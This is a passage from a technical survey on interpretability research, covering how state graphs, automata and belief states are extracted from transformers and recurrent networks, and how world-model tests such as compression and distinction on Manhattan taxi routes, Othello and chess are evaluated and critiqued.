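Activation patching tests for use. The experimenter runs the network on a "clean" input and on a "corrupted" one that leads to a different answer. The experimenter then repeats the corrupted run, but overwrites some of its activations with those from the clean run. If the answer moves towards the clean one, the overwritten activations carried information that the network uses. To measure the shift, let *LD* be the log-probability of the clean answer minus that of the corrupted answer. The score is

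(LD(patched) − LD(corrupted)) / (LD(clean) − LD(corrupted)).

If *LD* is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 after patching, the score is 6/8 = 0.75. A score of 1 means the patch fully restored the clean answer.

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* used both tools on the models trained to track permutations. On a sequence of eight moves, a network that takes one step per layer would have the right state for the first two positions after two layers and the first three after three, while a network that combines moves would have it for the first four after two layers and all eight after three. The results matched combining, which some models did after first computing parity, and showed no evidence of step-by-step simulation. In these models, the intermediate activations represent moves from one arrangement to another, which correspond to stretches of a path through the graph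 rather than to its nodes.

### Treating encoder outputs as states

*Automata Extraction from Transformers* (Zhang, Wei and Sun, 2024) extracts automata from BERT and similar encoders, which read a whole string at once and classify it. Each string begins with a marker symbol, and the classifier uses only the last layer's vector at that marker. The method treats this vector as the state. For the string 101, it runs the encoder on 1, 10 and 101 and takes the three resulting vectors as successive states.

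The encoder doesn't compute the vector for 101 from the vector for 10, so these states have no transitions of their own. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and call the transitions a "simulation". To supply them, they trained a recurrent network to reproduce both the transformer's labels and its vectors, and then applied Weiss and colleagues' query method to the recurrent network. The automaton is therefore a summary of a stand-in. (Agarwal and colleagues' theoretical route from transformers to weighted automata also goes through a recurrence that the transformer doesn't perform.)

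They tried 16 languages, with about a thousand strings for each. The transformer learned 11 of them well, and for eight of those the automaton agreed with it on every test string. The table includes all five languages that it failed to learn:

| Language | Transformer's accuracy | Stand-in agrees with transformer | Automaton agrees with transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
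| Tomita 3 | 92.2% | 90.0% | 97.3% |
| parity | 50.1% | 49.9% | 99.6% |
| Tomita 5 | 53.1% | 77.9% | 75.7% |
| Tomita 6 | 50.2% | 52.9% | 76.0% |
| binary numbers divisible by 3 | 47.8% | 65.3% | 69.1% |
| binary numbers divisible by 5 | 51.4% | 70.3% | 72.2% |

The parity figures are hard to reconcile. If they were all measured on the same strings, the automaton can agree with the stand-in on at most 50.3% of those strings, even though L\* built the automaton from the stand-in. Even the 99.6% may mean little. About half the test strings belong to the language, so a transformer that gave nearly every string the same answer would score 50% on the task, and a one-state automaton would match that transformer almost perfectly. Precision and recall would show whether this happened.

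The transformer learned to recognize binary numbers divisible by 2 and by 4, a test that depends only on the last one or two digits. Divisibility by 3 or 5 requires tracking a running remainder. The failures don't prove that transformers can't do this, because this transformer had far fewer training strings than Liu and colleagues' networks and, unlike them, wasn't given the correct state after every symbol.

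For some of the languages that the transformer learned imperfectly or not at all, the automata had about 30 states, while a correct automaton has fewer than 10. Zhang and colleagues read the extra states as a sign that the transformer had memorised particular sequences. They may be right, but L\* also adds states to reproduce irregular errors, and some of these errors may come from the stand-in rather than the transformer. The automaton for divisibility by 3 gave a different answer from the transformer on 31% of strings, so its nodes are weak evidence about what the transformer does.

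Training the stand-in on the transformer's vectors helped. With labels alone, the automaton's agreement with the transformer fell from 76% to 51% on Tomita's grammar 6 and from 97% to 93% on grammar 3. The vectors therefore contain information about the transformer's behaviour that the labels on a thousand strings don't provide.

### Beliefs in place of nodes

A model that predicts the next symbol of a random source has a different problem from a classifier because it can't observe the source's state. The best it can do is keep a probability for each state, and these probabilities together are called a belief. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for such beliefs in transformers' residual streams. The residual stream is the running vector at each position, to which every layer adds its result.

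One of their examples is a source that emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, over and over. It has three states. An observer who starts at an unknown point gives each state a probability of 1/3. To update the belief η after a symbol *x*, the observer computes

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probabilities of emitting *x* while moving from one state to another, and dividing by the total makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that the first symbol is a 1. Either the source was due to emit 1, or it was at the random digit and happened to emit 1, which is half as likely. The observer now believes with probability 2/3 that a random digit comes next, and with probability 1/3 that a 0 does.

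Two beliefs can give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. For example, 0 and 1 are equally likely at the start and again after the observer has seen 10. If a 0 comes next, an observer who has now seen 100 can be certain that a 1 follows, while one who has seen only 0 gives it a probability of 2/3. A good predictor therefore has to distinguish the two situations. There are seven possible beliefs in all, so a graph of the predictor needs seven nodes, although the graph of the source has only three.

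For other sources, the number of beliefs is infinite. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols. Its beliefs, plotted as points in a triangle, form a fractal. They fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the last layer's residual stream to the correct beliefs, and the mapped activations reproduced the fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the map sent every point to the centre of the triangle.

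A graph with a few nodes would merge beliefs that lead to different predictions. Adding nodes would reduce the resulting error but not eliminate it. The three-node diagram of Mess3 correctly describes the source of the data, but predicting from it requires a belief over the nodes.

The researchers used a second process, with 36 beliefs, to test whether the transformer stores more than its next prediction. Many of those beliefs lead to the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the transformer's representations closely followed the distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95), and followed the distances between next-symbol predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). The whole pattern appeared only when the researchers joined the activations of all the layers, so an extraction method that clusters the activations of one layer would have missed it.

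These results come from probes, and Shai and colleagues note that they didn't test whether the transformer updates its beliefs by anything like the formula above. Their sources had three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. They also cite a hand-built transformer that predicts the 36-belief process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

### Discrete sources, continuous networks

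Even a recurrent network that imitates a discrete source needn't have one region of activation space per state. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks to turn random noise into outputs with the same statistics as those of a hidden Markov model. Without noise, the activity of every network they analysed settled at a single point, rather than at a separate point for each hidden state. With noise, it moved around closed loops, slowing down in some regions and crossing quickly between them. Interventions on a small group of "kick neurons" confirmed that they set off the crossings.

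In networks that imitated a chain of states, the slow regions corresponded to different outputs, but their number didn't grow with the number of hidden states, which ranged from two to five. The networks produced finer gradations in output by changing how the output layer mapped the same loop to outputs. Clustering the activations and counting the slow regions would therefore give the wrong number of states for the longer chains, even though the outputs matched the HMM. Casey's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns deterministic computations that still work under noise, and these networks need the noise to work.

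Training can also impose discrete states. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) fine-tuned transformers so that certain layers or attention heads output the sum of the *k* vectors most similar to their activation, chosen from a fixed list of vectors called codes. With *k* = 1, each of these components is in exactly one of finitely many states at each step. The codes resemble the centroids of state-regularised recurrent networks, but each layer or head has its own list.

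They tested it on sequences from a machine with 100 states, each with ten possible successors. In the layers they examined, individual codes responded to individual states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. Replacing the active codes with those of another state shifted the predictions almost entirely to that state's successors, provided the swap covered several layers. This is good evidence that the modified network represents the states and uses them.

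The original network produced legal transitions 96.8% of the time, but the network with readable codes did so only 63.7% of the time. Allowing 128 codes at once raised this to 95.8%, but a sum of 128 codes is much harder to read as a state. In a language model with 410 million parameters, using eight codes per attention head reduced next-word accuracy from 50.5% to 46.7%, about the same as an unmodified model with 160 million parameters. A graph of the codes also describes only the retrained network, and the original may work differently.

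### Markovian Circuit Tracing

In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) built state graphs from the activations of unmodified transformers and tested them against a known source, an HMM with four hidden states and six symbols. Three versions of the HMM shared the same transition probabilities but differed in how clearly the symbols revealed the state. In the "easy" version, three of the four states emitted a characteristic symbol with probability 0.72 or more, while in the "hard" version no state emitted any symbol with probability above 0.25.

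For each version, X trained five two-layer transformers from different random seeds, 15 in all. Every one came close to the best possible predictions. X then built a graph for each network in the following steps:

1. Collect activation vectors from one place in the network and sort them into four clusters with k-means.
2. Use the true states of the source to decide which cluster stands for which state.
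3. Freeze the clusters, run the network on new sequences and count the moves between clusters.
4. Compare the resulting probabilities with the source's, using KL divergence averaged over the four states.

Several controls went through the same comparison. One used an untrained transformer with the same architecture, one shuffled the cluster labels, and one assigned states at random. Lower values are better:

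| Version | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled labels | Random states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 | 0.359 |
| medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 | 0.359 |
| hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.359 |

For comparison, a graph in which every arrow has probability 1/4 would score 0.367. The easy graph scores much better, but the hard graph contains almost no information about the source's transitions.

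In the easy version, the untrained network gave nearly the same graph as the trained one, and the difference of about 0.006 is well within the variation between seeds (p = 0.32). This is probably because even an untrained transformer's activations encode recent symbols, and in the easy version a recent symbol is a good clue to the state. If the easy graph were compared only with shuffled and random labels, it would seem to show what the network had learned. Only the medium version provides evidence of learning, because there the trained network beat the untrained one for every seed, by 0.049 on average (p = 0.009).

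The same control weakens the evidence from belief probes. A linear probe recovered the correct beliefs from the trained networks with R² between 0.78 and 0.93. It did about as well on untrained networks, and a probe that saw only the last four symbols did as well or better. The fractal in Shai and colleagues' network became clearer with training, so this doesn't overturn their result. But when the source is simple, a probe may succeed because of information already visible in the input.

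X also checked whether the clusters form a first-order Markov chain. Knowing the current cluster improved the prediction of the next by 0.104 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) in the easy version, 0.032 in the medium version and almost nothing in the hard version. Also knowing the one before it added only 0.011 nats in the easy version, 0.005 in the medium version and nothing in the hard version.

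X used two kinds of activation patching to test whether the clusters matter to the network's output. In a swap, X replaced an activation with one from another sequence, in either the same cluster or a different one, and measured how much the output changed. If a cluster is a real state, a swap within it should change the output little. In state forcing, X replaced the activation at the twelfth position with the average activation of a chosen cluster and measured the distance between the network's output and the symbol probabilities of the corresponding state.

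| Version | Swap within a cluster | Swap between clusters | Distance without forcing | Right cluster forced | Wrong cluster forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy | 0.009 | 0.236 | 0.785 | 0.323 | 0.938 |
| medium | 0.007 | 0.080 | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.394 |
| hard | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.039 | 0.022 | 0.023 |

In the easy and medium versions, the clusters clearly affect the output. Forcing the right cluster brings the output closer to the target, though not all the way, and forcing the wrong one moves it slightly further away. In the hard version, forcing the wrong cluster improves the output about as much as forcing the right one, so the improvement doesn't depend on the state.

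Another comparison used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a larger set. Researchers often use such features because they tend to be easier to interpret. Here they didn't improve the graph. The divergence was 0.117 with the features and 0.114 with the raw activations in the easy version, 0.258 and 0.221 in the medium, and 0.416 and 0.360 in the hard. X tried only one fixed autoencoder, with 128 features and two epochs of training, so a better one might do better.

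A second set of transition probabilities gave the same decline from easy to hard. Still, the evidence is narrow. It comes from a single-author preprint that covers toy models, one place in the network and five seeds. X supplied the true number of states and used the true states to name the clusters, neither of which would be possible with a model of natural language. The untrained-network control for the graphs was added to the original plan later. X states that the evidence does not support state-machine claims about frontier models trained on natural language.

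### Boxes and objects in larger language models

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested claims about internal states on language models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. The models read a description of seven boxes and their contents, followed by instructions to add, remove or move objects. They then had to complete a sentence about what one box contains. A state graph for this task would have a node for each arrangement of the objects. Seven objects, each in one of the boxes or in none, could require 8⁷ nodes, or about two million.

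If a model updates such a state as it reads, its activations at the end of the text should encode the contents of every box. Tang and colleagues trained one set of probes to identify which box each object was in, and another to identify whether each object was in the box named in the question. In CodeLlama-13B, the first set was right less than 30% of the time for objects mentioned in the text, where chance is about 12%. The second set was right nearly 90% of the time, where chance is about 50%. The model seems to gather the contents of one box when the question comes, rather than keep a record of all seven. The first result doesn't prove that such a record is absent, since the model might store it in a form that a linear probe can't detect, although similar probes did succeed for the box named in the question.

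The model doesn't appear to work through the changes to that one box in order, layer by layer. If it did, probes for the box's earlier contents should succeed in earlier layers than probes for its final contents. Instead, the earlier contents were readable in about the same layers, only less accurately, which suggests that the model combines the relevant instructions in parallel. It doesn't appear to use the layered composition found in the permutation-tracking models either. Tang and colleagues suspect that this is because the box task names its objects in the text, so a model can retrieve a name without computing every intermediate state.

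They then used patching to study individual instructions. For "put", attention heads at the end of the text attend to the mention of the box and retrieve the position of the object linked to that box. For "remove", the model attaches a tag to the object that suppresses its name in the answer. In a state graph, removing a jar from Box 2 changes only the contents of Box 2. But the model's tag isn't tied to a box, so it can suppress the object's name in answers where the name belongs. Tang and colleagues used this mechanism to predict kinds of error that existing tests had missed, then found those errors in the models' answers. Cancelling the tag inside the model corrected some of them.

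## Do correct next-step predictions show that a model has the right transition graph?

Street networks and board games have known state graphs, so researchers can train a model on routes or games alone and then check which graph its outputs imply. They can't make the same comparison for a language model because nobody has a complete state graph of natural language.

The simplest check is whether each predicted step is legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can pass this check in almost every state without knowing which state it is in. In the paper's example, players drop disks into seven columns until every column is full. The state is the number of disks in each column, and a move is legal if its column has room. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 stores nothing about the board. But if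 each column can hold 1,000 disks, no column is full in (1000/1001)⁷ = 99.3% of the states, and in all of those states every guess is legal.

Perfect next-step prediction would be enough to show that a model has the right graph. Vafa and colleagues prove that if a model allows exactly the legal next steps after every possible history, it also allows exactly the same sequences as the true automaton. But a model can predict next steps almost perfectly and still have a graph that is far from correct, because two states may differ only in what is legal much later. For one pair of game boards in the paper, the shortest continuation that distinguishes them is four moves long, and some continuations distinguish them only at the 30th move.

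### Compression and distinction

The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that some continuation separates any two states of a minimal automaton. Vafa and colleagues define the Myhill–Nerode boundary of two states as the set of continuations that are legal from one, illegal from the other, and can't be cut short without losing the difference. They built two tests on it:

- **Compression** takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both.
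- **Distinction** takes two histories that lead to different states and compares the model's boundary with the true one. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's boundary that is real.

In the automaton for "no three 0s in a row", the histories 1 and 10 lead to different states because the first ends in no 0s and the second ends in one. Both states allow 0 or 1 next, so a next-symbol test can't separate them. The boundary between them contains only the continuation 00, which is legal after 1 and illegal after 10.

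One faulty model, a "guesser", always allows both symbols. Another, a "cautious" model, rejects any 0 that would be the third among the latest four symbols. The cautious model never produces an illegal string, so it gets a perfect score for legal next steps.

| Test | Histories | Guesser | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 1 and 01 (same state) | passes | fails |
| Distinction, recall | 1 and 10 (different states) | 0 | 1 |
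| Distinction, precision | 1 and 10 (different states) | no boundary | 1/3 |

The guesser allows the same continuations after every history, so it passes the compression test but can't distinguish any states. The cautious model fails the compression test because it allows 00 after 1 but not after 01, where adding 00 would produce 0100. It finds the true boundary between 1 and 10, but it also allows 010 and 100 after 1 and not after 10. Both continuations are legal after either history, so only one of the model's three distinctions is correct.

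A trained network gives every symbol some probability, so the tests need a threshold above which a symbol counts as allowed. Vafa and colleagues used 0.01. They also couldn't list every continuation, so for the compression test they sampled 30 continuations after one history and checked them after the other. A pair of histories failed if even one symbol fell below the threshold.

### Taxi rides in Manhattan

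The main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, counting each one-way stretch as one street. Each training sequence gave an origin and a destination, then listed compass directions, such as "N" or "SW", until the ride ended. A state consists of the current intersection and the destination, so there are about 21 million states.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on three kinds of route: shortest paths between the endpoints of real taxi rides (2.9 million sequences), shortest paths with random traffic delays added (31 million), and random walks (91 million). For new pairs of endpoints drawn in the same way as the training pairs, 96% to 99% of the generated routes were valid, and 97% of those from the shortest-path model were the shortest possible.

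| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The scores for legal turns are rounded, and no model was perfect. The random-walk model distinguished different states almost perfectly but treated two routes to the same state alike only half the time. This second measure, the compression score, was 100% when the researchers compared only the next turn after the two routes.

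They then forced detours on the models by replacing some of their turns with random legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination. These are the shares of routes that stayed valid:

| Turns replaced | Shortest paths | Shortest paths with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
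| 75% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |

The two shortest-path models scored low and also collapsed under detours, so these results agree. The random-walk model is harder to interpret because it handled detours well until they made up most of the route, even though it supposedly fails to recognise half the states. When the detours were the legal turns that the model ranked lowest, its validity at 75% fell to 0.51.

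### Does the acceptance threshold change the verdict?

Vafa and colleagues repeated the tests on smaller samples with other thresholds:

| Threshold | Random walks, compression | Random walks, recall | Shortest paths, compression | Shortest paths, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.29 |

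With a very low threshold, almost everything counts as allowed, so a model starts to resemble the guesser, with high compression and poor recall. No model gets a perfect result on both tests at any threshold, and Vafa and colleagues conclude that the verdict holds across thresholds. They found the same when they counted the top few turns as allowed instead of using a threshold.

This is convincing for the shortest-path models, which do badly everywhere. For the random-walk model, the size of the failure depends heavily on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.0001, it scores 0.79 for compression and 0.97 for recall, which hardly fits the paper's description of its models as "very far from recovering the true street map". However, the detour results don't depend on the threshold.

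### Othello and seating puzzles

A transformer can pass both tests. Vafa and colleagues applied them to two existing models of the board game Othello, one trained on championship games and one on synthetic games. Both models were good at predicting legal next moves, and a probe could read the board from each model's activations. But the synthetic-game model scored 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures, while the championship model scored 0.00 for compression and 0.27 for distinction recall. When the researchers replaced 10% of each model's moves with random legal ones, 97% of the synthetic-game model's games stayed valid, compared with 5% of the championship model's.

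A likely reason is that strong players avoid most legal moves. A model trained on their games has little evidence about whether an unseen move is illegal or merely bad. The same is true of a taxi model trained only on shortest paths.

The third test used large language models and puzzles about three people in three seats. A state is the set of seating arrangements that fit the statements so far, and a new statement is legal if at least one arrangement survives it. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 for compression and 0.56 for distinction recall. The best of the eight models on compression, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, scored 0.53. (The paper's text says that no model exceeded 0.4, which contradicts its own table.)

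These scores are weak evidence that a model has the wrong graph. The researchers asked each model in words whether a statement was possible, and the model failed if its answers after two equivalent histories differed on any of five statements. A model that judged 90% of statements correctly, with independent errors, would pass only 37% of the time. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't describe current systems.

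### The redrawn street map

The best-known result of the taxi experiment is a picture. Vafa and colleagues drew random pairs of intersections, had the random-walk model generate 6,400 routes between them, and used an algorithm to fit the routes into a single street map. It followed these rules:

- The intersections are the real ones, in their real positions.
- If a turn matches a real street, the route follows that street.
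- If it doesn't, the algorithm adds a false street labelled with the model's direction. The street can end at any intersection within half a mile, and the algorithm picks the one that lets the route continue for the most steps.
- An intersection has at most one outgoing street in each compass direction and at most four in total.
- If a route can't satisfy these rules, the algorithm gives up on it.

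On the resulting map, the false streets, drawn in red, cross over other streets, and some have impossible orientations, such as a street labelled northwest that leads east.

Only part of this comes from the model. The model wrongly produced "NW" at an intersection that has no street to the northwest, but the algorithm chose where that street ends. Its rules limit the street's length but not its compass direction. If false streets had to run in the direction of their labels, the impossible orientations would disappear and more routes would probably fail to fit. The flyovers also depend on the rules, because a street that is allowed to be half a mile long can pass over many others. Even the starting point of a later false street can be an artefact, because after an illegal turn the algorithm continues from the endpoint it picked.

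Vafa and colleagues also drew maps with a limit of one mile or eight streets per intersection, and these looked incoherent too. Under the original limits, the algorithm failed on 1,987 of the 6,400 routes. Allowing eight streets per intersection reduced this to 1,491.

The map doesn't show probabilities, so a single illegal turn adds a red street even if the model would rarely repeat it. It also can't show compression failures, because all routes to an intersection lead to the same node, with the same streets available. In the compression test, the model often allowed different continuations after different routes to the same intersection.

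The drawn map adds to the scores when it is compared with a map drawn from deliberately corrupted routes. The researchers took valid routes, changed the label of a random turn in some of them so that errors were as common as in the model's routes, and drew the map again. This map was much closer to the real one than the map drawn from the model's routes, so the model's errors are not isolated mistakes in writing down a direction. After an isolated mistake, the rest of the route still fits the real streets, so the algorithm can usually join two neighbouring intersections. But a model with a correct map that had lost track of its position would also do badly in this comparison, because its later turns would fit streets somewhere else.

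### A correct map with the wrong position

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, argue that this is what happens. They found a direction for each intersection in the activations of the same random-walk model. With these directions, they could identify the current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. Linear probes also predicted which intersection a legal turn leads to, with 89.2% accuracy at intersections left out of the probes' training.

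They edited this information to test whether the model uses it. In 200 scenes, they replaced the direction for the taxi's current intersection with the direction for another intersection one move from the destination. The model then chose the turn that would reach the destination from the new position 93% of the time, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when the edit used random intersections.

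The model's thousands of intersection directions share a small part of its activation space, so they overlap. When the signal for the true position is weak, the direction for a wrong intersection can become the most active. This happens mainly when the taxi has already made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such states make up only 0.1% of the states in rides like those in training. On the routes used to redraw the map, which connect more distant points, they made up 5.4% of states and accounted for 57% of the failures.

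The model also tends to store intersections close together if they have the same legal turns. If it confuses two of them, its next turn is usually still legal, so next-turn accuracy can stay high while the model's position is wrong. Legal turns are also weak evidence that the model can find its way. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the part of the activations that encodes the direction to the destination, more than 99% of turns remained legal, but the share of distant destinations the model reached fell from 94% to 23%.

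They also dispute what the compression test measures. In 146 pairs of routes, the activations identified the shared intersection correctly after both routes, including in all 94 pairs that failed the test. They then kept 60 pairs of routes fixed and changed only the destination. The compression score was 0.98 when the destination was one to four moves away and 0.17 when it was more than 60 moves away. A pair fails if any turn in any of its 30 continuations falls below the threshold, so the score depends heavily on the length of the continuations. With 30 continuations of 50 turns each, a model that had an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of failing each check would pass only 47% of pairs.

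The opposite error is also possible. In an early checkpoint of a similar model, only 1.8% of rides stayed on real streets, but the checkpoint scored 0.40 for compression because it allowed the same wrong continuations after both routes.

This reply changes the reading of the random-walk results, but the model still fails Vafa and colleagues' definition, under which a model recovers the graph only if it allows the right sequences. The loss of position explains only part of this failure. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the true position after every move, compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69 and the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

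The reply also doesn't hold for the models trained on shortest paths, where the same method read the position reliably for only 13% and 17% of intersections. A trained probe did better on the shortest-path model, with 92% accuracy overall, but edits based on it changed the model's turns less often than edits based on the averaged directions.

*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) applies the compression and distinction tests inside the network by comparing the sets of neurons that are active after two prompts. The overlap is the number of neurons active after both prompts divided by the number active after at least one. If 8 neurons are active after both and 12 after at least one, the overlap is 0.67. Compression is the overlap for prompts that lead to the same state, and distinction is one minus the overlap for prompts that lead to different states. This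 method avoids the acceptance threshold, but overlap alone doesn't show that the neurons cause the output.

### Longer training and other objectives

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) reports on new models trained on the random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. With the ordinary next-token objective, 97.0% of routes between unfamiliar endpoints were valid, and compression was 0.65. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues also trained a model to predict its own next activation vector from the current one and the next token, which pushes it towards the step-by-step updates of a recurrent network. This raised the share of valid routes to 98.7%, compression to 0.71, and the share of valid routes under random detours from 85% to 95%. The map that Vafa and colleagues' algorithm drew for this model had sparse, mostly local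 false streets.

Compression and robustness don't always improve together. Teoh and colleagues trained one model with another objective, which involves predicting several tokens. It scored only 0.32 for compression but 87% under detours, slightly better than the next-token model. The exact scores depend on the implementation. Beckmann and colleagues ran the original test code on the released next-token and next-activation models and got compression scores of 0.52 and 0.56.

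These models made fewer illegal turns than the original random-walk model, which is much wider and has 1.5 billion parameters. Transformers trained on this data can therefore do better than the original model did. The comparison doesn't show that smaller models are better, because these models also trained for longer.

### Searching for an illegal chess move

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid the acceptance threshold, which they call "ad hoc". They ask only whether a model is sound, meaning that it chooses a legal next move after every legal history. Soundness is a weaker requirement than having the right graph, since the cautious model above would pass.

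They trained 24 chess models and had each play against an adversary that always chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. None of the models was sound. On ordinary test games, the models trained on the largest datasets chose legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. But one of them, trained on ten million random games, made an illegal move in 97% of its games against the adversary and in 67% of its games against an opponent that moved at random.

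A model trained on 16 million human games seemed sounder when games began with openings from its training data, with an illegal move in just under 40% of them. The figure rose to 86% when Balogh and Jelasity started from 60 random legal moves instead. Random training data therefore doesn't guarantee soundness, and a model trained on good play can look sound only because its games stay close to its training games.

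They also found less evidence than Beckmann and colleagues did that the model uses the state a probe can read. When an opponent tried to mislead a probe that reads the board from the activations, most of the illegal moves by models trained on large datasets were also illegal on the board the probe read. The models made these moves even though their activations contained enough information to rule them out.

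## Can a smaller graph be a worse explanation?

Researchers studying reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, have found several cases in which the smallest state graph hid what the agent was doing. Unlike models of street maps or chess, most agents have no known state graph to compare with, and graphs of very different sizes can reproduce the same behaviour. The smallest is the natural choice because minimisation doesn't change a machine's outputs.

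An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. At each step, a recurrent policy network receives an observation (such as a video game frame), updates its memory vector, and picks an action.

### From a game-playing network to a Moore machine

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, turned such networks into Moore machines whose outputs are actions. The procedure has six steps:

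1. Run the trained network and record its memory vectors and the features it computes from each observation. For Atari games, the researchers mixed in random actions so that the recordings covered more situations.
2. Train two autoencoders, one on the memory vectors and one on the features. An autoencoder compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs the input from the code. Here, each unit of the code can only be −1, 0 or 1.
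3. Insert both autoencoders into the policy network, so that everything it sees or remembers passes through a code.
4. If the imperfect reconstructions have hurt its play, fine-tune the combined network to match the original's action probabilities.
5. Run it again. Each memory code that occurs becomes a state, each feature code becomes an input symbol, and each step fills a cell of the transition table.
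6. Minimise the machine, and merge input symbols that have the same effect in every state.

On artificial tasks with a known correct machine, the procedure found exactly that machine in 11 of 12 trials. It also recovered the minimal automaton for six of the seven Tomita grammars, although grammar 5 required the longer of two code lengths. With the shorter code length, the minimised machine for grammar 5 had 115 states instead of four.

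For six Atari games, no one knew what the machines should look like. These are the results with 64 units in the memory code and 100 in the feature code:

| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | States before minimisation | States after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 380 | 4 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 49 | 33 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 1,173 | 13 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 |
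| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,335 | 1,495 | 8 |

Minimisation didn't change the score in any game. The losses in Breakout and Space Invaders came from the autoencoders, which reconstructed some rare situations badly.

The machines suggested how each policy used its memory. In the Pong machine, each input symbol leads to the same next state whatever the current state, so the action depends only on the current frame. The Bowling machine has a single input symbol, so its actions don't depend on the screen. It plays a fixed opening and then repeats a loop of actions, which someone watching the game might not notice. The Freeway policy always moves up, whatever is on the screen. Koul and colleagues left open what the individual states of these machines meant.

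### Waiting for the ball and losing it

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, looked for those meanings and concluded that minimisation obscured them. In a minimal machine for MsPacman, for example, one state handled frames from both the start and the end of the game, and frames both with and without a ghost nearby.

A made-up machine shows how this happens. It controls a paddle that has to return a ball:

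| State | Action | Ball approaches | Ball moves away | Ball passes the paddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waiting for the ball | stay | returning | waiting for the ball | ball lost |
| returning | move | returning | waiting for the ball | ball lost |
| ball lost | stay | returning | waiting for the ball | ball lost |

"Waiting for the ball" and "ball lost" have the same action and the same successors, so minimisation merges them into one "stay" state. "Ball moves away" and "ball passes the paddle" then have the same effect, so the last step of the procedure merges those symbols too. The new machine outputs the same action as the old one on every input, and its abstraction error is zero. But an agent that returns ten balls and one that misses ten now produce the same trace, alternating between "move" and "stay".

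The merge may also make predictions about the whole game less accurate. If the next ball takes longer to arrive after a miss than after a return, the merged node violates lumpability.

A further problem with machines extracted from real runs is that their transition tables contain only the steps that occurred. The Pong machine with 380 states has 374 input symbols, so its table has 142,120 cells, most of them probably blank. The minimisation algorithm used in these experiments, which dates from 1959, was designed for incomplete tables and can merge two states whenever their filled cells don't conflict.

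Suppose a policy always plays left, right, left, stay. Its machine is a chain of four states with no branches. If the two "left" states never received the same observation symbol, the algorithm can merge them, but the symbol received in the merged state then determines whether "right" or "stay" comes next. The smaller graph makes the policy appear to react to the screen, although it plays a fixed sequence.

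### Keeping the decision points

Danesh and colleagues therefore started from the unminimised machine and simplified only the drawing, with four reductions:

- A chain of states without alternatives becomes one dotted arrow, labelled with its length.
- A loop that the agent runs through only once becomes part of the chain, since nothing decides when to leave it.
- Several arrows between the same two states become one arrow with a count.
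- A person marks the steps at the start and end of a game when actions have no effect, and one arrow replaces them.

The states that remain are decision points, where the next state depends on the observation. One Bowling machine had 630 states but only five decision points.

To find out what a decision depends on, differential attention compares two observations that lead to different branches. For each code unit on which they differ, it divides the difference among the pixels so that their shares add up to the whole. Averaging the size of these shares over the units gives a map of the pixels that matter most for the choice.

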